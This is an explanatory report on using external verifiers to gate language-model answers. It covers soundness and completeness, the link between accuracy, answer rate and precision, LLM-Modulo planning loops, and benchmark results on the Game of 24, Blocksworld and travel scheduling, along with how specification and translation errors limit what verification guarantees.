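# Gating a reasoning model's answers with an external verifier: accuracy, refusal and guaranteed correctness

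## How a verifier gate works and how its results are measured

A verifier gate consists of two programs. One proposes an answer to a question, and the other checks the answer before it reaches the user. The system returns the answer if it passes the check, and otherwise tries again or gives no answer. The proposer is usually a large language model. The checker can be almost anything that returns a yes or a no, such as a few lines of arithmetic, a proof checker, a set of unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected one), or a second language model acting as a judge.

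The arrangement makes sense when checking an answer is easier than finding one, a property that V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, call the asymmetry of verification. The Game of 24 is a common small example. The player gets four whole numbers and has to combine them, using each once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets, so that the result is 24. There are up to 7,680 ways to arrange four numbers, three operators and the brackets, while checking a proposed solution takes three sums. (A computer can run through all 7,680 in an instant, so nobody needs a language model for this. Researchers use the game as a test bed because nobody can dispute what counts as a right answer.)

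### From a question to an answer, a retry or a refusal

The generator, which proposes answers, is here a reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, often thousands of words, before answering. Such models tend to do better when they use more computation to answer a question, even without further training, which is called test-time scaling. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes two ways to use the extra computation, letting the model reason for longer or drawing several answers to the same question. The second works, as do a gate's retries, because a language model picks its words partly at random, so another run on the same question can produce a different answer.

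The generator reads the question and writes a candidate answer, which the verifier accepts or rejects. The gate is the rule that acts on this verdict. If the verifier accepts the candidate, the gate emits it. If the verifier rejects it, the gate requests another, up to a retry budget of N candidates per question. When the budget runs out, the gate refuses, meaning that the system emits no answer. Many papers call this "abstention", and it is unrelated to a chatbot declining a harmful request. A retry may start from scratch or, as in LLM-Modulo, give the generator the verifier's feedback. Some systems, such as *interwhen* (Bhat, Chanda and colleagues, 2026), check parts of the reasoning while the generator is still writing.

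A model's benchmark score is an average over many questions, so it can't show whether a particular answer is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but his question may be of a kind that the model always gets right or of a kind that it nearly always gets wrong. Asking the model to explain itself is a weak remedy, since it may give a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. Bob would worry less with a model that scored 99%, but he would still need a way to check the answer to his own question.

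### What a verifier can get right and wrong

A candidate is either correct or wrong, and the verifier either accepts it or rejects it, which gives four cases.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is correct** | True acceptance: a correct answer goes out | False rejection: the system discards a correct answer, then retries or refuses |
| **Candidate is wrong** | False acceptance: a wrong answer goes out | True rejection: the system stops a wrong answer, then retries or refuses |

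The true acceptance rate is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and the false acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Suppose a generator writes 100 candidates, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and the verifier accepts 72 of the correct ones and 1 of the wrong ones. Its true acceptance rate is 72 out of the 80 correct candidates, or 90%, and its false acceptance rate is 1 out of the 20 wrong ones, or 5%.

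A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong candidate and complete if it never rejects a correct one. Neither property is enough on its own, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A verifier can also easily lose one of these properties by accident. In the Game of 24, for example, the solution for the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). This equals exactly 24 in fractions, but ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the intermediate results and gives 23.99999999999999. A verifier that tests for strict equality with 24 would reject this correct answer, making it incomplete. Using exact fractions avoids the problem. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) uses SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, as its sound verifier for the game, and counts any expression that SymPy cannot read, such as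 one with unbalanced brackets, as a failure.

A sound verifier never accepts a wrong candidate, no matter what wrote it. A false acceptance rate is a frequency that depends on which wrong candidates a particular generator writes. A verifier that accepts none of 1,000 wrong candidates from one generator therefore has a low false acceptance rate on that generator's mistakes, but it may still accept wrong candidates from another generator.

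Amit and colleagues define the same idea formally. Their verifier queries the model over several rounds before it decides. Soundness requires that for every question, every wrong answer and every possible opponent, however powerful, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s*, a small number called the soundness error. They expect a person to prove this mathematically for the verifier's algorithm, without using a test set. Completeness requires only that some ideal prover can always get the correct answer accepted. A real model can produce the correct answer but fail to prove it, in which case the verifier rejects it.

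In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) call a verifier with no false acceptances an oracle. Proof checkers are their main example, and they class unit tests and language-model judges as imperfect. False rejections worry them less, because the system can generate more candidates until a correct one gets through. They count it as a false rejection when a proof checker runs out of time on a correct proof. This is the safe convention for a gate, because the gate then never accepts an answer that the checker has not finished checking.

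In most of this literature, a "false positive" is a false acceptance. Bhat and colleagues, in their theoretical analysis, use "positive" for a flagged violation, so their "false positive" is a false rejection.

### Accuracy, answer rate, precision and pass@N

The verifier's two rates describe only the verifier, but a user cares about the whole system's output. Three counts are enough to describe that output: *Q*, the number of questions; *E*, the number of answers the system emits; and *C*, the number of those answers that are correct.

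Accuracy is *C*/*Q*, the correct answers as a share of all questions, so a refusal counts as not correct. Answer rate is *E*/*Q*, the share of questions that get an answer. Precision is *C*/*E*, the share of emitted answers that are correct. The count *E* cancels when the last two are multiplied:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{Q} = \frac{E}{Q} \times \frac{C}{E} = \text{answer rate} \times \text{precision}$$

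A system that answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 570 right has an answer rate of 60%, a precision of 95% and an accuracy of 57%. Any two of these figures give the third, but any one alone can mislead. Precision is the easiest to inflate, because a system can skip all but the questions it finds trivial. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) makes this point and also reports a less obvious example. In its experiment, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1-32B was given 30 hard competition problems and answered only when its own confidence passed a threshold, with no external verifier. At high thresholds, longer reasoning sometimes lowered precision (which the paper calls "accuracy"), but the model had not necessarily got worse, because it was answering more questions, some of them harder.

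The fourth figure, pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. It describes the generator's output before a verifier filters it. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Large Language Monkeys* on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues to fix. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one sample per issue, and 56% with at least one of 250 samples.

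For a gate that draws fresh candidates, accuracy cannot exceed pass@N, because no verifier can accept a correct answer that the generator never wrote. A verifier that is both sound and complete reaches this limit, because the gate then emits a correct answer whenever the N candidates contain one. Without a verifier, correct candidates often go unselected. Brown and colleagues found that majority voting and learned scoring models stop improving after several hundred samples, although pass@N keeps rising.

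### "Coverage" and "soundness" in the literature

Two of the terms that a reader will meet in these papers have conflicting meanings.

Brown and colleagues use "coverage" for pass@N, and so do Bay and Yearick. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) goes as far as to call coverage the primary measure of a language model's reasoning capacity. Research on selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer, uses the same word for the answer rate. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026), for example, computes coverage as answered cases divided by all cases. The confusion is easy to miss because with a sound and complete verifier the two quantities are equal: the system answers exactly those questions for which a correct candidate turned up. With a bad verifier they come apart completely. A judge that accepts everything gives an answer rate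 of 100% even where pass@N is 10%. (Stroebl and colleagues also speak of the "coverage" of unit tests, meaning how much of a program's behaviour the tests exercise.)

Papers use "soundness" in different senses. For Amit and colleagues, it is a logical property of a verifier, with a bound that holds in the worst case. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) measures it by counting false acceptances, and reports 23 of them for its own verifier, along with 18 false rejections. In the strict sense, a single false acceptance makes a verifier unsound. Bhat and colleagues apply the word to the system's output instead. Their "100% soundness" means that every answer shown is consistent with the verifiers. This amounts to 100% precision only if the verifiers are sound, since a gate whose verifier accepts everything would also meet the definition. In this report, "sound"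 describes only verifiers, and "precision" is the percentage of emitted answers that are correct.

### Gating and ranking

A checking program can also be used to rank answers instead of gating them. Many systems draw N candidates, score each one and return the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate independently against a criterion of correctness, from ranking, which picks the best of the group. They admit that the boundary can be unclear, partly because people often call rankers "verifiers".

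When every candidate is wrong, a gate with a sound verifier refuses to answer, while a ranker returns the highest-scoring wrong answer with no sign to the user that it is wrong. Since a ranker always returns something, its answer rate is 100%, and its precision can be no higher than its accuracy. Majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer, has the same weakness. Bay and Yearick show that when the model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples only makes majority voting more likely to return it. A designer can turn a ranker into a gate by setting a minimum score below which the system refuses, but the resulting gate is only as trustworthy as the scores.

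In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe and colleagues (2021) trained models on labelled solutions to judge whether a new solution was correct. Calling a learned scorer a verifier goes back to that paper. Stroebl and colleagues class the work as ranking.

### A worked example

Bhat and colleagues report that Phi-4 Reasoning, an open model from Microsoft, solves 77.97% of their Game of 24 puzzles unaided. On a set of 1,362 puzzles, that is 1,062 solved and 300 unsolved. Their verifier checks that the expression uses each of the four given numbers exactly once, and no other numbers, and that it evaluates to exactly 24. Without the first rule, 12 × 2 would pass on any puzzle. These two rules define a correct answer, so a verifier that applies them with exact arithmetic is sound and complete.

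If this verifier checks the model's answers with a retry budget of one, the model gets only one candidate per run. We can calculate the new figures, counting a run that ends without an answer as wrong.

| | No gate | Gate, one candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers emitted | 1,062 | 1,062 |
| Wrong answers emitted | 300 | 0 |
| Refusals | 0 | 300 |
| Answer rate | 100% | 77.97% |
| Precision | 77.97% | 100% |
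| Accuracy | 77.97% | 77.97% |

The gate turned 300 wrong answers into 300 refusals. Accuracy stayed the same because the gate added no new solutions, but Bob's problem is solved because any answer he now receives is correct. This guarantee comes from the gate alone, so it would also hold for a model that solved 5% of the puzzles, though Bob would rarely get an answer.

To raise accuracy, the system has to improve on its first candidate, through a retry or feedback. Bhat and colleagues ran this kind of loop with a stronger model, Qwen3-30B, which solves 95.01% of the puzzles unaided. Accuracy rose to 98.53% with up to two candidates per puzzle and to 99.49% with up to four. The four-candidate version used only about 6% more text than the unaided model, since the loop stops as soon as a candidate passes. The unaided model misses about 68 puzzles and the two-candidate loop misses about 20,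 so the second attempt solved about 48 of the 68, or roughly 70%. This is well below the 95% success rate on first attempts, as one would expect when the puzzles left for a retry are mostly the hard ones.

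## Retrying until an exact verifier accepts

In the Game of 24 example, retries added only about four points of accuracy, because the model already solved nearly every puzzle without them. They can add far more on planning problems, where the answer is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a desired one. A program can check such a sequence exactly, and until recently language models were bad at writing one, so planning became the main test bed for retrying against an exact verifier.

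The best-known design is LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. The name alludes to satisfiability modulo theories, a technique in which a logic solver proposes solutions and specialised programs check them. The same group calls the system LRM-Modulo when the generator is a large reasoning model.

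### The LLM-Modulo loop

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, built the loop for travel and scheduling problems. They use the word "critic" for a verifier that can also report what is wrong with a candidate. A run goes like this:

1. A program writes a prompt containing the problem, the required output format and one or more solved examples.
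2. The generator writes a candidate plan.
3. A format critic checks that a program can read the plan.
4. If it can, further critics check the plan, each against its own rule, such as the budget or the availability of flights.
5. If any critic objects, a controller merges the objections into a new prompt, together with the original problem and the rejected plan, and the generator tries again.
6. The loop stops when every critic accepts, and the system emits the plan. If ten rounds pass without that, the system refuses.

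In one example, a user wants a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a plan that broke the chosen room's minimum-stay rule and included an invalid breakfast on the third day. The next prompt contained a list of both problems and a request for a corrected plan.

A critic can return a bare rejection, the first error, every error, or a suggested repair. Kambhampati and colleagues also allow "soft" critics, which judge matters such as style and may be language models. The correctness guarantee comes only from the "hard" critics. If these are sound and together check every requirement, every plan the system emits is correct, but whether it emits one depends on the generator.

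People take no part in the retries. An expert helps to write the rules once per domain, and a user may clarify the request once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues want nobody re-prompting the model by hand, partly because of the Clever Hans effect. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Someone who knows the right plan can steer a model towards it in the same way, without noticing.)

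### What a plan validator checks

Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description lists the available actions, the starting state and the goal. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action is possible, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.

The standard toy domain is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves one block at a time. Suppose that block C sits on block A, that A and B stand on the table, and that the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it. For a six-step plan, the validator does the following:

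| Step | Preconditions to check | State after the effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lift C off A | C is on A, C is clear, the hand is empty | Hand holds C; A is clear |
| 2. Put C on the table | Hand holds C | C is on the table and clear; hand is empty |
| 3. Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | Hand holds B |
| 4. Put B on C | Hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C and clear; hand is empty |
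| 5. Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | Hand holds A |
| 6. Put A on B | Hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B; hand is empty |
| End | Goal: A is on B and B is on C | Both hold, so the validator accepts |

A plan that starts by picking up A fails at once because C is on top of it. A plan that moves C to the table and then puts A on B runs without error, but the validator rejects it at the end because B is still on the table.

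Any plan the validator accepts is correct, because the validator tests the plan against the definition of a correct one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, define a correct plan as a sequence of actions that can be executed from the initial state without violating a precondition and that ends in a state satisfying the goal. The validator starts from the exact initial state and, because nothing in these problems happens by chance, can compute the exact state after each action. It checks each action's preconditions along the way and compares the final state with the goal. This takes a single pass through the plan, however hard the plan was to find. VAL, the validator in most of these experiments, does this for any problem in ordinary PDDL, but it checks the plan only against the problem as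 described, which may differ from the one the user has.

### The o1 experiments

In the early experiments that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, GPT-4 solved about 34% of 600 Blocksworld problems when given one example and one try. With feedback from VAL, it reached 82% within 15 rounds. It also reached 70% with feedback on Logistics, a domain about delivering packages, but only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same problems as Blocksworld with misleading names. For example, an action may be called "succumb" and require "pain". The renaming doesn't affect VAL or a classical planner, which searches for plans using the PDDL description. VAL accepted few plans because GPT-4 rarely wrote a correct one under the strange names.

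OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, tested it within weeks, published a preprint that October, and added the open model DeepSeek R1 in the journal version. The group's code repository, *LLMs and Planning*, lists the scores without a verifier in the loop:

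| Test set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (600 problems) | 54.8% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Mystery Blocksworld (600) | 0% | 52.8% | 43.3% |
| Mystery Blocksworld with randomised names (600) | – | 37.3% | 25.8% |
| Harder, longer Blocksworld (110) | – | 23.6% | 53.6% |

On ordinary Blocksworld, a reasoning model with one try beat GPT-4 with fifteen rounds of feedback. The scores in the lower rows left much for a verifier to improve, and the group put o1 in a loop with one on its hardest test sets. One of these was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares in a cramped warehouse. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reports that o1-preview solved about 10–12% of the Sokoban problems directly and about 43% in the loop. Retries help when the generator sometimes gets a problem right. The smaller o1-mini seldom did, and it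 solved only about 10% even in the loop.

Retrying multiplies the cost of using an already expensive model. Valmeekam and colleagues object that o1's queries are expensive, slow and unpredictably priced. They conclude from a case study that other ways of using computation can do just as well as o1 at the same price. o1's prices are now out of date, but someone with an exact verifier can still buy many cheap candidate answers instead of one expensive one, because the verifier rejects the wrong ones.

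### Travel and scheduling

Gundawar and colleagues ran their loop on four tasks written in ordinary English. Each cell shows two accuracies, the first with a single direct answer and the second with up to ten rounds.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plans with hotels, meals and a budget (180 problems) | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Multi-city trips (1,600) | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
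| Meeting friends around a city (1,000) | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Finding a time for a meeting (1,000) | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

Overall accuracy rose for every combination of model and task, but even the best system still failed on three out of four travel plans. The loop helped little on the hardest travel problems, trips through ten cities, where GPT-4o went from 0 to 6 correct out of 200 and GPT-4o-mini stayed at 0. It helped much more on the hardest meeting problems, which involved seeing ten friends. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 11 to 32 correct out of 100 on these, a bigger gain than on meeting problems overall.

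The critics in these tests were the benchmarks' own grading programs, but in a real application someone has to write the critics. Gundawar and colleagues found that critics written by GPT-4-Turbo worked as well as the originals after small corrections. Even the official programs had gaps. The grader for meeting times compared each answer with a single stored solution, so it rejected other times that suited everyone until the researchers fixed it. The critic for meeting friends checks only that each meeting is possible, although the task is to meet as many friends as possible.

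A system can also improve on these numbers without more retries. *TriFlow* (2025) reports 91.1% on the 180 travel problems, also with GPT-4o. It splits the work into retrieval, planning and at most eight rounds of correction. LLM-Modulo had ten rounds and reached 23.9%, so the gap must come mostly from how the systems build and repair their candidates.

### Newer models

Some language models can now solve hard planning problems, contrary to earlier claims that they can't plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduces 360 new problems in eight domains, far harder than the usual ones. Its Blocksworld problems go up to 477 blocks and over 1,000 steps, compared with 5 blocks and 16 steps in older tests. The plan validator VAL checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini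 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, solved 245. The best classical planner solved 234. With all names replaced by random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, but GPT-5 fell to 152.

Their set-up amounts to a gate without retries. It discards any plan that VAL rejects, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 accepted plans give it an answer rate of 68% and a precision of 100%.

Reasoning models can fail on problems that look trivial. Monti and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120B on Sokoban puzzles with one box in a straight corridor, where the player only has to walk and push in one direction. Performance fell steadily once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. The prompts showed the corridor as a row of typed characters, and the researchers attribute most of the errors to miscounting its length. A validator would catch all these mistakes, but a model that can't count the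 squares may well make the same mistake when it retries.

*TREK* (2026) tested agents on planning 533 solvable trips. The best agent, GPT-5.6, produced a fully satisfactory plan for 46.2% of them. Of its plans, 86.3% were physically executable, but only 50.7% met all of the traveller's stated and unstated needs. An exact verifier could help make plans executable, but one is hard to write for needs that the traveller never stated.

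### Feedback or fresh samples

A loop with feedback gives the generator both more tries and information about what went wrong. Stechly and colleagues separated these two effects. They ran GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four domains, including the Game of 24 and graph colouring, which requires colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In the feedback conditions, the model had up to 15 rounds and saw all its earlier attempts. In the fresh-sample conditions, it received only the original prompt every time, with no hint that it had already tried. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

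| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no checking | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks and criticises its own answers | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Exact verifier, bare rejection | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Exact verifier, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Exact verifier, all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Exact verifier, 15 fresh samples | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
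| Exact verifier, 25 fresh samples | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers, no verifier | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-criticism made results worse in three of four domains. In graph colouring, this happened because the self-checking loop kept rejecting correct answers until it ran out of rounds and was left with a worse one. In a separate test as a judge, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Majority voting barely changed the results, and nearly all of the improvement required an exact verifier.

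Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, and that most of the benefit comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. This is reasonable for three of the domains, where the differences between kinds of feedback are small enough to be chance in samples of 100 problems. Blocksworld is a real exception, since feedback on the first error left 13 problems unsolved there, while 25 fresh samples left 28 unsolved.

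A little arithmetic helps to explain why fresh samples run out of steam. If each candidate had the same independent chance *p* of being correct on every problem, a gate with an exact verifier and a budget of *N* would have

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If GPT-4 had the same chance of solving every Blocksworld problem, *p* = 0.40, 15 samples should solve over 99.9% of them. They solved 68%, and ten more samples added only four percentage points. The chance of success must therefore vary greatly between problems, and GPT-4 must almost never succeed on many of them. Drawing more samples from the same prompt rarely solves those. Feedback changes the prompt, so it can change the chance of success if the model can use it. GPT-4 apparently could in Blocksworld, but in Mystery Blocksworld, being told that an action "requires the pain object" seems not to have helped.

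Gundawar and colleagues found more value in feedback. When GPT-4o-mini looked for meeting times, it consistently did worse over 50 rounds if it was told only that its answer was wrong than if it was given the full list of errors. Giving it just the first error worked about as well as the full list. However, they ran their models at temperature 0, where a model chooses the most likely word at each step and so gives nearly the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. Repeating a prompt would therefore have produced few new answers, so the loop depended on the prompt changing.

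They also tried changing what the generator sees without commenting on its plan. After a critic ruled out a hotel, they deleted that hotel from the information in later prompts. This raised GPT-4o's score on travel plans from 21.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o-mini gained less than half a percentage point. Asking GPT-4o-mini for several meeting times per round instead of one raised its score after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%, but it generated many more candidates.

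Fresh samples also use fewer tokens. Their total token count grows in proportion to the number of samples, whereas a feedback prompt that carries the whole history gets longer each round, so its total grows with roughly the square of the number of rounds. It makes sense to compare the two methods on the actual task, with the same token budget, before building elaborate feedback.

### Running out of tries

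When VAL accepts a plan, the user has a valid plan, but when VAL has rejected 15 plans, a sixteenth may still work. An honest refusal message is therefore "no plan found in 15 tries", not "this can't be done", because nobody has checked that the task is impossible.

To show that no plan exists, a program has to rule out every possible plan. In the three-block example, the blocks and the hand can be in only 22 states. If the goal were to have A on B and B on A, a program could visit all 22 and confirm that none meets it. With ten blocks there are nearly 59 million arrangements, so exhaustive search soon takes a lot of computation, though classical planners can prune it.

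Language models can also declare a problem impossible, but o1-preview did so unreliably. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it unsolvable problems, it correctly identified 27% of them and wrote complete but invalid plans for 54%. It also declared 11.5% of solvable problems with obfuscated names impossible.

VAL rejects every impossible plan, so the system correctly refuses to answer unsolvable problems, but only after using its full budget, which makes these problems the most compute-intensive. The gate can't check a claim that a problem is unsolvable, because the claim contains no plan for VAL to run. If the system stopped whenever the generator made such a claim, o1-preview's false claims of impossibility would turn solvable problems into refusals. Unless an exhaustive search can confirm the claim, it is safer to count it as another failed candidate and keep trying.

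The best models have become much better at spotting impossible trips. In *TREK*, GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97.0% of impossible trips, about twice its success rate at planning possible ones. This figure doesn't measure how often it would wrongly refuse a possible trip. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark of geographic tasks, found a similar gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 97.1% for consistency in judging whether a journey was feasible, but about 19–21% on most measures of the route itself.

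This may not hold for smaller models. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of planning question. Larger models and longer reasoning gave better answers about what a single action does, but hardly better answers about which states are reachable. A model needs to work out which states are reachable to judge correctly that a problem is impossible.

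### Why not use a classical planner?

Fast Downward, a classical planner that needs no language model or retries, solved every instance that Valmeekam and colleagues tested. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional solver can be orders of magnitude more efficient for problems of this kind.

Kambhampati and colleagues reply that most real problems don't arrive in a form that a solver accepts. A planner needs the whole problem in one formal language, and each such language limits what anyone can express. A gate only needs critics, which may be separate programs in different languages, simulators, or even people. They compare this to NASA mission planning, where each specialist can at best say they have no objection to a plan.

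This is a good argument for messy problems, but it fits Gundawar and colleagues' own demonstrations less well. They acknowledge that scheduling problems translate well into constraint satisfaction problems, a standard input for solvers. Once the calendars are in a table, a few lines of code can find a time when everyone is free. The language model is useful there for reading the request, and a program could do the rest.

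Fast Downward's perfect record is also partly due to easy tests. On the harder problems of Corrêa and colleagues, the strongest classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 of 360 with 30 minutes per problem, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. But Scorpion Maidu ran on a single processor core, whereas a large language model needs a cluster of specialised chips.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and the planner Scorpion Maidu also have different strengths. In Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches, Gemini solved 44 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, which is about planetary exploration, Scorpion Maidu solved 31 and Gemini solved 16. VAL can check plans from either one, so a system could run Scorpion Maidu first, since it is cheaper to run, and call Gemini only when it fails. Using whichever solved more problems in each domain would solve 279 of the 360 problems, and trying both on every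 problem would solve at least as many.

Another way to combine them is to have the language model write the PDDL problem and let a classical planner solve it. Monti and colleagues tried this on their corridor puzzles, using GPT-5-mini and an expert-checked domain description. They call this "LLM-Modulo" too, although here the model writes the problem and never proposes a plan. The improvement was modest. Only 7 of the 320 runs failed because of PDDL syntax errors. More often, GPT-5-mini wrote a valid description of a corridor of the wrong length, and the planner returned a correct plan for that corridor.

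## What a verified answer has been verified against

A verifier compares a candidate answer with a specification, an exact statement of what counts as correct. If the specification differs from what the user wanted, a wrong answer can pass a sound verifier. For example, GPT-5-mini described the corridor incorrectly, and a plan validator would have accepted the resulting plan because it would have checked the plan against the same description.

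The Game of 24 hardly has this problem, because its rules are already exact. But most questions are asked in ordinary language, and it takes several steps to get from such a question to an answer labelled "verified".

### The chain from question to verdict

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, a product that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service can take parental leave. An employee writes that they work full time and have been there for 18 months, and asks whether they can take leave. The chatbot answers yes. Language models translate this exchange into three formal statements: full-time is true, months of service is 18, and eligible is true. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical formulas, then confirms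 that eligibility follows from the rule and the other two statements.

This verdict is only as good as five links:

1. **Specification:** the written rule says what the company meant.
2. **Translation:** the formal rule means the same as the written one.
3. **Extraction:** the values that reach the verifier are the ones in the question and the answer.
4. **Code:** the verifier's program applies the formal rule correctly.
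5. **Trusted core:** the software underneath, such as the solver or the compiler, works correctly.

If the employee had written "18 weeks" and the language models had recorded 18 months, the solver would have approved leave for someone with about four months of service. AWS says the solver's step is mathematically sound but warns that the translation may contain errors, and it tells customers to check the translation first when a result seems wrong.

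If all five links hold, the gate emits no wrong answers. Whenever a wrong answer does go out, at least one link must have failed, and the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

$$P(\text{wrong answer emitted}) \le p_{\text{spec}} + p_{\text{translation}} + p_{\text{extraction}} + p_{\text{code}} + p_{\text{core}}$$

Here each *p* is the probability that the link fails at some point while the system handles one question, including any retries. The bound holds even if the failures are related. With some invented figures:

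| Link | Probability of failure per question |
|---|---|
| Specification | 2% |
| Translation | 1% |
| Extraction | 0.2% |
| Code | 0.05% |
| Trusted core | 0.001% |
| **Sum** | **3.251%** |

On average, at most 33 questions in 1,000 get a wrong answer. If the system refuses 400 of the 1,000, those 33 are among the 600 it answers, so precision could be as low as 94.6%. Precision may be much higher, because many failures are harmless. For example, a mistranslation that makes the rule too strict leads to a refusal.

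In this example, making the trusted core perfect would improve the bound by a thousandth of a percentage point, while halving the specification failures would improve it by a full point. The specification's failure rate is also the hardest to measure, because measuring it requires someone who knows what the user really wanted.

### Rules that leave something out

τ²-bench is a benchmark of simulated customer service. In its telecom tasks, an agent (a language model that acts by calling software tools) fixes phone problems and tops up data while following a written policy. Bhat and colleagues had a language model turn this policy into verifiers that check the agent's tool calls. The success rate of Qwen3-30B rose from 32.17% to 42.11%.

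The researchers then read the records of a few runs and found that the policy was incomplete. For example, it allowed a top-up of "at most 2GB" where the task needed exactly 2GB. An agent that added 1GB would have obeyed the written rule but failed the task. With extra rules learned from these records, the same model's success rate reached 71.10%.

Enforcing the written policy gained about 10 percentage points, and adding the rules it had left out gained another 29. The 2GB rule was only one of these. The new rules came from failures on the benchmark itself, so some of the second gain may not carry over to another company's customers. But coding the original policy more carefully would not have found the missing rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which blocks agents' actions using rules in the logic language Datalog, also acknowledges that enforcing a policy cannot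 recover a condition the policy omits.

Vague rules can cause the opposite error. On AgentSafetyBench, a set of tasks with hidden dangers, one rule tells agents not to call tools before they have the necessary information. Bhat and colleagues' verifiers enforced a cautious reading of such rules. The agent's safety score rose from 48.75% to 58.34%, but its helpfulness on tasks it could have completed safely fell from 98.24% to 95.38%.

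Rules can also contradict each other, and *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tries to detect such contradictions before anyone relies on the rules. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so if the rules conflict, a solver that only checks whether an answer follows from them would approve any answer. AWS's product checks for this case separately and reports it as "impossible".

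Sometimes the generator supplies part of the specification. In *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a checker for causal claims. They prove it sound and complete relative to a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, but they let a language model draw the graph. If the model leaves out a real influence, the checker can approve a conclusion that is false in reality.

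### Translation into a formal language

Researchers call the translation of ordinary language into formal statements autoformalization. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, give the example "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model might turn this into any of the following:

- every request carries some valid credentials, such as a password-like key;
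- both computers prove their identity with certificates;
- both computers use certificates, and the request also carries a signed token that authorises payments.

If a service handles card payments and the industry's standard demands proof of payment-specific authorisation, a formula that translates this as "some valid credentials" is too weak, and a verifier that enforces it will accept insecure systems. A formula that is too strong will instead make the verifier reject secure systems. A designer who has to err should err towards the stronger formula.

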